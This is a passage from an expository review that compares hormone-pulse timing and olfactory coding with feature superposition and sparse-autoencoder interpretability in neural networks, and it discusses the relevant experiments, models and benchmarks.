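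A fast activator combined with a slow inhibitor is enough to make a gene prefer slow pulses. Suppose each pulse briefly activates a gene and also adds one unit of an inhibitor, which decays with a time constant of 60 minutes. If the pulses are T minutes apart, the amount of inhibitor left when the next one arrives is z = 1/(e^(T/60) − 1). Let the gene's response to each pulse be 1/(1 + (az)²), where a is its sensitivity to the inhibitor. These are the total responses over a day for three genes:

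| Time between pulses | Not inhibited (a = 0) | Moderately inhibited (a = 1) | Strongly inhibited (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 180 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| 60 minutes | 24 | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| 120 minutes | 12 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| 240 minutes | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first gene responds most to the fastest pulses, the second to hourly ones and the third to pulses two hours apart. These numbers are invented, but *Negative Feedback Governs Gonadotrope Frequency-Decoding of Gonadotropin Releasing Hormone Pulse-Frequency* (Lim, Pnueli and colleagues, 2009) reports the same order in a model of the real chemistry. In that model, GnRH activates three enzymes, ERK1/2, JNK and p38. The α-chain gene needs only ERK1/2, the LHβ gene needs ERK1/2 and JNK, and the FSHβ gene needs all three. The active enzymes also raise levels of the phosphatases that switch them off.

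Lim and colleagues simulated 24 hours of pulses at each of the five intervals in the table. The α chain peaked at the 8-minute interval, LHβ at 60 minutes and FSHβ at 120. When they kept the phosphatases at constant levels, all three peaked at 8 minutes, so the feedback was what made LHβ and FSHβ peak with slower pulses. The result held when they changed each rate constant by 10%, one at a time, though the true rates could easily differ by more than that.

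Other mechanisms probably contribute. *Molecular Mechanisms of Dysregulated LH and FSH Secretion in Human Reproductive Failure* attributes part of the effect of slow pulses on FSHβ to activin, a BMP-related protein that raises FSH. Lambalk (2023), in *The enigma of the gonadotropin-releasing hormone pulse frequency governing individual secretion*, adds an explanation that involves no decoding inside the cell. FSH stays in the blood longer than LH, so LH falls further between widely spaced pulses. Lambalk also notes that the effect of pulse frequency remains unclear in patients, probably because ovarian and testicular hormones overwhelm it.

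Single cells may also get little information from GnRH. *Information Transfer via Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Receptors to ERK and NFAT* found that a cell's response carried less than one bit about GnRH concentration, too little to distinguish even two concentrations reliably, and that repeated pulses added little. However, the experiments measured how well cells distinguish concentrations, not pulse rhythms, and the pituitary can pool the output of many cells.

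### Insulin and growth hormone

Insulin rises sharply after a meal. Between meals it stays at a low basal level, with small oscillations every 10 to 15 minutes. In *Temporal Coding of Insulin Action through Multiplexing of the AKT Pathway* (2012), Hiroyuki Kubota, Shinya Kuroda and colleagues at the University of Tokyo found that AKT, a protein inside the cell, can carry several of these patterns at once. A pulse of insulin activates AKT briefly, and a steady supply keeps it active.

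Three molecules that AKT controls then respond to different parts of the pattern. S6K, which promotes protein production, responds to the brief rises. G6Pase, an enzyme that helps the liver release glucose, responds to the sustained level. GSK3β, which regulates the storage of glucose, responds to both. Later experiments with insulin infusions in living animals showed the same division in the liver.

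The division depends partly on the speed of each step. In *Decoupling of receptor and downstream signals in the Akt pathway*, Fujita, Toyoshima and colleagues (2010) showed that the pathway can act as a low-pass filter, so that a weak, lasting signal at the receptor has more effect downstream than a strong, brief one. In the simple model with τ = 60 minutes, an input of 4 that lasts five minutes raises y to only 0.32, while an input of 1 that lasts three hours raises it to 0.95.

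These differences could help explain why the liver often makes too much glucose and too much fat in type 2 diabetes. Insulin normally makes the liver produce less glucose and more fat. If the disease distorts the rhythm of insulin, one action could fail while the other continues. It is less certain whether cells generally use such differences. *PI3K signaling through a biochemical systems lens* states that there is no direct proof that cells use the timing of PI3K, the enzyme that links the insulin receptor to AKT, to tell signals apart.

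Growth hormone is a clearer case of a natural difference in rhythm. *Growth Hormone Deficiency and Systemic Metabolic Remodeling* reports that males typically release it in high pulses with little in between, while females release it more continuously. The two patterns activate different sets of genes in the liver. Daily injections do not reproduce either natural pattern.

### A pulse as part of a larger message

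*Hormone multifunctionalities* (2004), a theoretical paper, considers more than rhythm. It distinguishes the continuous small pulses that maintain a hormone's basal level from occasional larger ones. The basal level has consistent effects, but the effect of a large pulse may vary because each large pulse is part of a message made up of several signals. The other signals strengthen some of the hormone's actions and suppress others.

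On this theory, the same pulse of cortisol could have one effect when it coincides with a rise in adrenaline and another when it coincides with a rise in insulin. If five other signals could each be present or absent, one kind of pulse could take part in 32 messages. The pulse would then resemble an olfactory receptor, which helps identify many odorants, but only in combination with other receptors.

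Support for this theory is indirect. Studies of GnRH, insulin and growth hormone show that timing can change a hormone's effect, and studies of BMPs show that other signals can too. Neither set of studies shows that the body releases its large pulses in coordinated groups. A direct test would be to give animals identical pulses of one hormone while varying the signals that accompany them.

### Identifying an odour from its first receptors

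Timing could help an animal recognise an odorant even though the set of active receptors changes with the odorant's concentration. Primacy coding uses only the p receptor types most sensitive to the odorant, which respond first because the concentration at the receptors rises during each inhalation.

Suppose five receptors have sensitivities of 100, 50, 10, 5 and 1 to odorant A, and 1, 5, 60, 100 and 10 to odorant B. A receptor becomes active when its sensitivity times the concentration exceeds 1. At a concentration of 0.3, A activates receptors 1 to 4 and B activates receptors 2 to 5, so three of each odorant's four active receptors are shared. But A activates receptor 1 first and then 2, while B activates 4 and then 3, so with p = 2 the codes do not overlap. A stronger dose makes the receptors respond sooner without changing which respond first.

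Kepple, Giaffar and colleagues (2016), in *Deconstructing Odorant Identity via Primacy in Dual Networks*, showed how a circuit could recover the odorants from this limited information. It looks for the list of concentrations c, none of them negative, that minimises

Σⱼ (cⱼ + εcⱼ²/2)

where ε is small, while keeping (Wc)ᵢ at or above a fixed level γ for the p primary receptors and at or below γ for all the others. The decoder in compressed sensing must match the measured responses exactly. This one only has to match which receptors are in the leading group, so its answer is the same for a faint odour and a strong one.

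The circuit solves the dual problem, which means it computes a multiplier for each constraint rather than estimating c directly. The multiplier measures how strongly that constraint limits the solution. Multipliers, like firing rates, cannot be negative. A constraint met with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, which keeps many cells silent. Kepple and colleagues place the cells for the receptor constraints in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. A second group, possibly the granule cells of the olfactory bulb, prevents negative concentrations. Each of these cells is active only if its odorant is absent, whereas in the bulb model with repeated inference, granule cells represent the odorants present.

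Kepple and colleagues require p to be large enough that the possible receptor combinations outnumber the possible mixtures, and estimate p > k log d/log m. For a mouse with m = 1,000 receptor types, d = 1,000,000 possible odorants and k = 12 odorants in the mixture, this gives 24. But the estimate counts the same set of receptors or odorants again for each order it can be listed in. Counting each set once raises the minimum to 35.

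In behavioural experiments, animals can tell odours apart using about the first 100 milliseconds of a sniff, before all the glomeruli that will respond have done so. Giaffar, Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) cite this result in *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space*, and it held when the concentration varied at random. It shows that the early responses are enough to tell odours apart, but not that the brain ignores later ones when it has time to use them. They also cite an experiment that used light to control when receptors were activated, and found that the earliest glomeruli mattered most for identifying an odour. This is stronger evidence because the experiment changed the timing itself.

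Giaffar and colleagues also looked for primacy in the wiring of the fly's mushroom body. If the fly uses this code, Kenyon cells should take inputs from receptors that are highly sensitive to the same odorants. Pairs of receptors that were more often both among the five most sensitive to an odorant did tend to share more Kenyon cells, but the correlation was only 0.185. For each of 156 odorants, the team then found the single Kenyon cell whose inputs best matched the receptors most sensitive to that odorant. These cells matched no better than in randomly shuffled wiring. Groups of the 10 or 50 best cells matched better than in shuffled wiring, so if the fly uses primacy, it probably spreads each code over many cells.

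The primacy model has several weak points. The first receptors to respond may not be the most sensitive ones, since an odorant that dissolves slowly in mucus arrives late even at the receptor most sensitive to it. Antagonism is a bigger problem, because an odorant may bind a receptor strongly without activating it. Giaffar and colleagues leave antagonism out of their main model. Primacy also discards information about weak components. If one odorant in a mixture is much stronger than the rest, the first p receptors to respond may all be responding to it.

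The size of p is also unsettled. Giaffar and colleagues suggest 16 for mice, based on how many cortical cells respond to an odour. By the same count as before, 16 receptors out of 1,000 give enough combinations for mixtures of six odorants chosen from a million, but not for mixtures of seven. Mice might not need more if they usually recognise a complex odour as a whole instead of identifying each odorant in it.

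### What could count as time in a network

Language models have several kinds of order instead of pulses. One is the order of tokens, the words or word fragments into which a transformer divides text. Each token position has its own activation vector, so two features at different positions occupy separate copies of the same channels and cannot interfere until attention combines them. Two pulses of GnRH, by contrast, reach the same cell, where the effects of the first may still be present.

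Layer depth is a closer match to hormone timing, since a direction in the residual stream could carry one feature in early layers and another in later ones. But whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, whereas a hormone pulse fades on its own. A model also generates text in steps, adding each new token to its input, but earlier tokens remain available through attention, so this isn't a single channel that carries one message after another.

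Recurrent networks come closer to biology because they reuse one activation vector at every step. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, studied networks of the form

hₜ = Wₓxₜ + Wₕσ(hₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the input at step t and σ is either a ReLU or no change at all. The network had to reproduce each input after a delay of τ steps. In the linear case, an input that arrived s steps ago lies along the direction WₕˢWₓ, so the same feature has a different direction at each age. Keeping d features until they are due requires d(τ + 1) directions. Sharma and colleagues call it temporal superposition when these outnumber the dimensions.

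Interference can then occur in two ways. The readout may respond to a feature of the wrong age, or two features may add up to something that looks like a third. A ReLU on the output can prevent the first kind. If a waiting feature's direction points away from the readout, its contribution is negative and the ReLU removes it. The network can then turn the feature towards the readout when it is due. This works well only if inputs are rare. If a waiting feature contributes −0.8 just as another feature is due with a value of 1, the output is 0.2 instead of 1.

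Trained networks behaved this way. In a two-dimensional network with linear recurrence and a ReLU readout, the directions representing the inputs, from the newest to the one due for output, spanned about 90 degrees when inputs were frequent and about 270 degrees when they were rare. The change between the two arrangements was abrupt. Adding a ReLU to the recurrence also let the network erase an input as soon as it was no longer needed.

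A separate experiment gave two-dimensional networks five features of unequal importance. The networks kept all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps and one with longer delays. They kept a feature for the whole delay or not at all, because a feature lost before the network must output it is useless. Shi and colleagues report that only 8 to 54% of the trained networks, depending on the experiment, showed the arrangements that the paper analyses. The best networks with 100 dimensions and 75 features also used the same strategy, but the task only required them to repeat inputs, not to compute with them.

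Other designs avoid sharing dimensions between time steps. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that gives each time step its own block of dimensions and shifts the blocks along at every step. This is equivalent to having a dedicated channel for inputs of each age, so remembering 50 steps with 20 dimensions each takes 1,000 dimensions.

### When features should share a direction

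The analogy suggests that features sharing a direction in a language model should tend to be used at different positions or depths. Suppose an early layer writes one feature to the residual stream and a much later layer writes another that overlaps with it. The first feature interferes with reading the second unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Sharing a direction across depths therefore saves space only if the model removes each feature after its last use.

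The version about position is less distinctive because each position has its own vector, so it mostly restates the idea that overlapping features should rarely be active together. It adds something only where attention combines positions, which is also where a gate could keep the features apart, much as an enzyme does for hormones. The recurrent networks do not test either version, because they show one feature changing direction as it ages rather than two unrelated features taking turns along one direction.

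Related features could also show the opposite result. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from fitting features into too few dimensions, from structural interference, which reflects real relations between concepts. Related features may overlap because the model uses them at the same time, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the work of Prieto and colleagues, so the prediction should hold only for unrelated features.

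If unrelated features with a large overlap were active at the same positions and depths as often as equally frequent features with little overlap, that would count against the prediction. The idea of sharing across depth would also fail if early features usually stayed in the residual stream after their last use, because they would then interfere with later features along the same directions.

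## Where the comparison between biology and neural networks breaks down

The hypotheses so far may not describe either noses or network layers well. They treat both as the same problem, in which many signals share a few channels and a decoder has to recover them. But animals may never separate a mixture into its odorants. Nobody has a list of a network's features, networks compute with their features as well as storing them, and a neuron can respond to several unrelated things even when there are plenty of channels.

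### Smelling a mixture without separating it

People are poor at naming the odorants in a mixture. *Psychophysical Analysis of Complex Odor Mixtures* (Laing and Jinks, 2001) reviews more than a decade of experiments in which volunteers smelled mixtures of familiar odorants and named the ones they recognised. They rarely got more than three right. Three weeks of daily training did not raise this limit, and perfumers had the same limit. A later review, *The perception of odor objects in everyday life*, adds that telling people which smell to look for does not help.

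The limit also applies to whole smells such as chocolate, cheese and lavender, which can each contain dozens or hundreds of odorants. No single odorant in chocolate smells of chocolate. Volunteers could pick out up to three whole smells from a blend. People cannot identify any of the odorants in a mixture of about a dozen equally strong ones, so the volunteers should have recognised nothing if the brain worked from individual odorants. Laing and Jinks conclude that the brain stores a familiar smell as one item.

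Some information about the components survives in a mixture. Jinks and Laing (2001), in *The analysis of odor mixtures by humans*, asked 14 people to identify the odorants in mixtures of up to four, and with four they did no better than chance. When 21 people instead described the same mixtures using a list of 146 terms, their descriptions still included many qualities of some of the odorants. People sometimes noticed most of an odorant's prominent qualities but still could not identify it.

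A blend can also have an odour of its own. Newborn rabbits that had learned to respond to one of two odorants ignored a 30:70 blend of the two, but responded to a 68:32 blend. To people, the 30:70 blend smells more of pineapple than either odorant alone.

Mice do much better at an easier task. Rokni, Hemmelder and colleagues (2014), in *An Olfactory Cocktail Party*, trained 13 mice to lick a spout whenever a mixture contained either of two target odorants. The mixtures had up to 14 components from a set of 16. Once the mice had learned the task, more than 60% of the mixtures were still new to them. They were right 94% of the time with single odorants and 85% with 14. The experiment allowed 49,149 different mixtures. Naming one of them would take 15.6 bits if all were equally likely, whereas the choice to lick or not conveys at most one bit.

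More than 90% of the mice's errors were false alarms. Rokni and colleagues imaged the glomeruli of other mice and estimated how much of a target's activity pattern each background would cover. Performance fell as this masking increased, but it depended much less clearly on how closely the whole mixture resembled the target. Masking below 0.7 had no effect, so the mice could apparently detect the target without most of its pattern.

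This task does not require separating the mixture. Mathis, Rokni and colleagues (2016), in *Reading out olfactory receptors*, found that a linear decoder using about 15 glomeruli could match the mice. About 100 trials were enough to train it, according to the paper's highlights in Neuroscience News. A decoder trained only on single odours did badly on mixtures, because a glomerulus's response to a mixture is not the sum of its responses to the components. Mice trained the same way also failed. If their brains had already separated the odorants, they should have had little trouble, so their failure is good evidence that mice learn a decision boundary for the task instead.

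These results weaken the case for using olfaction as a model for a full decoder, whether the decoder works by repeated correction, elimination or sparse optimization. Honeybees seem to identify more components than people or rats, but none of these experiments shows an animal identifying everything present, as a sparse autoencoder is meant to do. Later neurons in a network, however, are in much the same position as the mice, because each needs only the features relevant to its own output. Hypotheses about how interference affects one readout therefore remain plausible, including the hypothesis that a readout stays accurate until other features cover most of the channels it uses.

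### A trillion odours or ten

In 2014, Bushdid and colleagues reported that people can discriminate at least a trillion odours, which, if correct, would be impressive for a code with about 400 channels. The team made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 odorants from a set of 128 and asked 26 people to pick the odd one out of three vials, two of which held the same mixture. This was harder when the two mixtures shared more components. With 30 components, people could discriminate about half of the pairs once the mixtures differed in roughly half of their components.

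The trillion came from a calculation that treats mixtures as points in space and asks how many fit without crowding. If d′ is the number of components by which two mixtures must differ, the estimate for 30-component mixtures is

z = C(128, 30) / Σₓ C(30, x) C(98, x)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and x runs from 0 to d′/2. The numerator counts all the mixtures and the denominator counts those close to any given one.

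In *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, Gerkin and Castro (2015) showed that the estimate from Bushdid's team depends on the size of the experiment. The team tested 20 pairs of mixtures for each degree of overlap. With five pairs, the same analysis gives about 4,600 odours, the smallest number the formula can produce. With 185 pairs, it gives 10²⁹, the number of possible mixtures. More data should make an estimate more precise, but here it pushes the estimate towards a limit. The formula also ignores the gaps left when spheres fill a space, so it gives a maximum, which Bushdid's team wrongly reported as a minimum.

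Meister (2015), in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, found a more basic fault by applying the method to an imaginary microbe. Each odorant attracts or repels the microbe by one unit. The microbe adds up these effects and then approaches, avoids or ignores the mixture. The method estimates that it can distinguish 900 billion odours. Many pairs of mixtures produce different responses, but with only three possible responses, no more than three mixtures can all differ from one another. Meister also fitted the human data with a model with only ten distinguishable odours. People can surely distinguish more than ten, but the human experiment could not show it.

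Even if the trillion figure were correct, it would be the number of distinguishable mixtures, and the experiment used only d = 128 signals. Telling two mixtures apart does not require knowing what is in them. Similarly, a test that distinguishes two activation vectors does not show that anyone can recover the features behind them. The older figure of 10,000 odours is no better supported, since Meister calls it largely anecdotal. An error in that figure would matter less for the width calculations because they use log d, which increases by only a quarter when d rises from 10,000 to 100,000.

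### Features without an agreed list

Researchers cannot present a language model with a single feature the way a chemist can present a single odorant and later repeat the test. They have to estimate the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and Shi and colleagues list several ways in which the estimate reflects the estimation tool as much as the network.

Splitting occurs when a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several narrower ones. The training objective can favour splitting even when there is nothing finer to find, so the narrower latents may not reflect finer detail in the model. Makelov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with just two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, an autoencoder with 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best one with two.

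Absorption is less obvious. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", with directions at right angles and values of 1. An autoencoder that matched these features would activate two latents for "short". It can lower its penalty by using the "short" latent to reconstruct both features and leaving the S latent inactive for that word. If 9% of inputs are other S words and 1% are "short", the average penalty before multiplying by λ falls from 0.11 to 0.10, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Requiring directions of length 1 makes this reduction smaller but does not eliminate it.

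Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but missed "short". Removing a separate latent for that word sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. Across many autoencoders, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with width and sparsity. The tests covered only first letters, so rates for other concepts could differ.

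An autoencoder with fewer latents than features merges features that tend to occur together, because the merged direction reduces reconstruction error. This is called hedging. Making the autoencoder wider reduces hedging but can increase absorption, so changing its size may only replace one error with the other.

It is also unclear whether neural networks have a fixed list of features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents and used about four at a time, but it explained 55% of the variance in those directions, which suggests that many of the original latents were combinations. When they trained two smaller autoencoders from different random starts, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Larger autoencoders can agree much less. Gerasimov and colleagues found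 that the latents that don't reappear across runs have weak effects and lie mostly in subspaces that do reappear, as if each run represented the same information along different axes. Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Brzozowski and Chung report that one design that seemed unusually stable had started every run from the same directions.

None of this is evidence against superposition itself. In the absorption example, the two directions are at right angles and there are enough dimensions for both, so the autoencoder's objective alone causes the failure. The chemist's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because a list of odorants may not match what the olfactory system represents. For example, people apparently perceive the hundreds of odorants in chocolate as a single smell.

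Still, a chemist can control the inputs, and this affects which hypotheses researchers can test. They can test a claim about interference between two features in a small network whose features they chose, or in a language model using properties they can define from outside the model, such as the language of a text. Claims about subspaces may also hold across training runs. No reliable measurement currently supports claims that require counting all of a model's features, such as the share that have their own neuron.

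### Storing features and computing new ones

Receptors mainly detect which molecules are present. A network layer also has to compute features that were not in its input, such as "this is a question about a French city" from separate features for questions, cities and France. Computing features can require a far wider layer than storing them.

In 2024, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit worked out the difference between storing yes-or-no features and computing them. Storing d′ features for a linear readout takes a width of order log d′ if the number active at once is fixed. Suppose a network must instead compute d′ outputs, each true when two particular inputs are both true. The outputs could come in any order, and the same architecture must be able to produce every order if given the right weights. Specifying one order takes about d′ log d′ bits, which the weights have to hold. A layer of width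 m has about m² weights, so if each holds a few bits, m must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). For a million features, leaving out constants, computing them takes about 4,500 dimensions and storing them takes about 20.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active. But the limit applies to an architecture that can handle the whole family of tasks, and one particular task may need much less. Hänni and colleagues considered one task, computing every possible pair. In their design, each neuron connects to a random set of inputs and is active only when at least two of them are. A decoder reads a pair by averaging the activity of the neurons connected to both inputs. If the inputs themselves are in superposition, the network's width grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, even though the number of pairs grows as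 the square of that number.

Small trained networks can learn related codes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, two inputs that must be combined share a set of neurons, each of which computes the combination. Suppose neurons 4 and 10 handle "inputs 3 and 6", neurons 7 and 10 handle "inputs 2 and 4", and each neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If inputs 3 and 6 are true, neurons 4 and 10 are both active. If inputs 2 and 3 are true, only neuron 10 is active. That is half of each pair's code, so a threshold can reject both pairs.

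Researchers dispute whether training generally finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It beat the strategy of handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which they took as a sign that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a fixed random embedding that leaked a little of each feature into the others. The network's real target was therefore ReLU(f) + Mf, where M describes the leak, and the advantage disappeared when the leak was removed.

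Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the leak and changed the loss. With squared errors, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the others. With fourth powers, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons and shared each neuron among 10 to 12 features. With squared errors, spreading errors evenly over all 100 features gives a lower loss than dropping 50 of them only if each error is below 71% of the error on a dropped feature. With fourth powers, the limit rises to 84%, which helps explain the different results. Computation in superposition can therefore arise in training, but in this task it depended on how heavily the loss penalised large errors, and language models train on a different loss from either of these.

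Noses also alter signals along the way, through antagonism and normalization. In *Mixture Coding and Segmentation in the Anterior Piriform Cortex*, Penker, Licht and colleagues (2020) found that a normalization model also explains how neurons in the mouse cortex respond to mixtures. The fly's mushroom body comes closest to the theory. A Kenyon cell samples six channels at random and needs several of them active, so it closely resembles the neuron in Hänni and colleagues' design. But a fly passes its signals through this expansion once, while a language model computes with its features over dozens of layers, where small errors can build up. For deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues had to add a correction step after each computation, and the fly's short pathway doesn't show how to do that.

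Compressed sensing gives an estimate of how many features fit in an activation vector of a given width, but the number a network can compute may be much smaller. Hypotheses about how one layer holds and reads its features are therefore better supported than estimates of how many features a whole network can use.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic even when every feature has a direction at right angles to the others, as the earlier example of two rotated features showed. The likeness between a receptor that accepts many odorants and a neuron that responds to many features is therefore weaker evidence for the comparison than it seems, although it accounts for much of the comparison's appeal.

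A neuron may also respond to several inputs because the network combines them nonlinearly. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximate the two squares with separate groups of neurons. Every neuron then responds to both x and y. Someone who expected one neuron for each number would call them polysemantic, though the network has only two quantities to represent and no need to save space. The shared codes for pairs of inputs are similar, since a neuron has to receive both inputs in order to combine them.

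Some of the meanings people see in neurons may not be real. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of the language model BERT, and sets that scored highest along random directions. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of randomly chosen sets. A list of coherent themes for a neuron is therefore poor evidence of how the model stores its features. Polysemantic neurons can come from rotation, redundancy from noisy training or a shortage of dimensions, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

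Mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to combinations of things relevant to a task, poses a similar problem in neuroscience. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) showed that such mixing can make a population's activity easier for a linear readout to classify, but Orhan and Ma (2015) found that it can also make the separate stimuli harder to recover. The loss can be greater than that from halving the neurons' sensitivity.

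Superposition remains a plausible explanation for many polysemantic neurons. Researchers can avoid relying on it by stating hypotheses in terms of feature directions and how well a decoder recovers them, as predictions about readout errors already do. The prediction that wider layers should contain more specialist neurons concerns individual neurons, so it could hold because features line up differently with neurons, even if crowding stays the same.

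### Signals that come in families

Calculations with random matrices assume that every pair of signals is about equally unrelated. Odorants are not like that. Giaffar and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than ten dimensions account for over 80% of the variance in human judgements of odours. They propose that receptors have a correspondingly simple structure, in which the table of affinities is a product,

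K = RQ

Here Q lists D properties of each odorant, and R lists how sensitive each receptor is to each property. If D is about 10, the 300 or more receptor types provide only ten independent measurements. With 10,000 odorants, the largest overlap must then be at least 0.32, instead of at least 0.057. Among any eleven odorants, some mixture of at most five would produce exactly the same response as a mixture of the others.

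This may exaggerate the problem. Judgements of similarity could depend on a few dimensions even if the receptors supply many more. The scrambling test of Krishnamurthy and colleagues also suggests that more than a few properties determine the fly receptors' responses. Otherwise, scrambling the responses should have added independent measurements and made mixtures easier to recover, but it did not.

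Some families of odorants interfere with each other more than others. Half of the odorants used by Rokni and colleagues contained a tiglate group. When a mouse was looking for a tiglate, each extra tiglate in the background lowered its performance by about 3.4 percentage points, while other odorants made no clear difference. Yet the glomerular patterns of two tiglates were only slightly more correlated on average (0.49) than those of a tiglate and a non-tiglate (0.45). Average overlap is therefore a poor guide to which odorants an animal will confuse.

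Correlated features in networks also make it unclear what to count as one feature. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Each circle could be a single two-dimensional feature. It could also be a set of correlated features packed into a few dimensions, which is how the toy network of Prieto and colleagues produced its circle of months. If the circle of months is a single feature, the months overlap because the calendar is a cycle, and the overlap is part of what the network represents. If it is a set of features, the overlap comes from sharing dimensions, though correlations in the data make the sharing useful.

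Autoencoders tend to break such shapes into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, individual latents responded to local stretches of a curve, and that reconstruction kept improving long after there were enough latents to span it. To represent years, most of the autoencoders learned some latents for decades and others for the last digit. Broadly tuned receptors could similarly cover a range of carbon-chain lengths, each responding to a few neighbouring lengths. Counting latents or receptors would not reveal how many separate signals there are.

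Random matrices are still a reasonable baseline for unrelated features, and hypotheses about pairs of such features hold up best. When features are related, their overlap may be harmful, may help reconstruction, or may be part of their meaning, so predictions have to start from measured overlaps and how often the features occur together.

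## How to test the biological hypotheses in neural networks

A hypothesis borrowed from biology is informative only if it predicts something that compressed sensing, or a baseline such as linear regression, does not. For example, one hypothesis drawn from receptors is that the weights that read a nonnegative layer should sum to nearly zero. Ordinary regression on a nonnegative code gives much the same weights, so finding them in a network would be little evidence that it works like an olfactory system. The prediction that competition overtakes addition at about 1/p active features is more useful, because neither regression nor the standard recovery theorems predict such a crossover.

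The baseline also needs a sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that the penalty λ‖z‖₁ in a sparse autoencoder already makes features compete, because a feature stays active only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty. Comparing a competitive decoder with one that has no penalty would attribute to the biological mechanism an effect that standard sparse autoencoders already have.

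### Six levels of evidence for a feature

A test can succeed in a weak sense and fail in a stronger one. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

| Level | What researchers must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from h better than a guess that ignores h |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated error |
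| 3. Identification | A method finds the feature's direction from samples of h, apart from its sign and scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces h |
| 5. Causal deployment | Removing or strengthening the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

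Passing one level does not guarantee passing those before it. A random expansion may pass level 2 without passing level 3. Some simplified copies of a language model match its output exactly on a given prompt, but only because they include an error term for everything they fail to explain. These copies pass level 4, but that does not show that they pass level 6.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that a latent can match a feature's direction without detecting the feature. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, and looked for latents whose directions had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with a feature's direction. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a degraded autoencoder.

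Features stored in opposite directions explain the failures in the good autoencoder. If h = f₁ − f₂, a latent that points along the first feature also matches the second with its sign reversed. The latent activates for the first feature but not the second. Subtracting its direction from h still strengthens the second feature, so the latent can steer a feature it cannot detect, and researchers have to test detection and steering separately. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, Bal used a looser cosine threshold of 0.5 and found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, one of them inactive. A few latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

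Shi and colleagues also define a measure of superposition as a whole, called the packing degree. It is the number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover within a stated error, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would show that a layer holds more readable features than dimensions. They found no measurement of it in a trained language model. Failing to recover the features with one decoder would not show that the value is below 1, because another decoder might succeed.

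### Benchmarks and measures that already exist

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most realistic synthetic test so far. It represents 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features occur hundreds of times as often as others. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Training one autoencoder on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 chip, so repeated runs are practical.

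The benchmark scores how well learned directions match the true ones separately from how well latents detect features. It measures detection with F1, which combines misses and false positives and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with the true labels on the same activations reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear readout can therefore detect these features well, and much of the autoencoders' error must come from learning without labels.

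Matching pursuit, which selects one latent at a time, explained the most variance but was poor at recovering features. As the features' directions overlapped more, it explained even more variance while its F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it uses accidental overlaps to rebuild the activations. This is a reason not to judge repeated inference by reconstruction, but it doesn't show that all iterative methods have the same problem. Vafaii and colleagues found on the same benchmark that BeFOND's lead grew with overlap. BeFOND also has a learning rule designed to learn rare features as fast as common ones, so a clean test of repeated inference would use the same learning rule for every decoder.

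Every feature in the benchmark is a straight direction by construction. A method that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a way to count misses in real models without a list of true features. A language model reads 15 snippets of text that activate a latent, then writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new snippets that activate it. In an autoencoder with a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new snippets, and 23 on at most a fifth.

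The new snippets might have been bad imitations, so the team had human judges check them. The judges rated 79% of the snippets that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of genuine examples. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew wider, in all seven designs tested.

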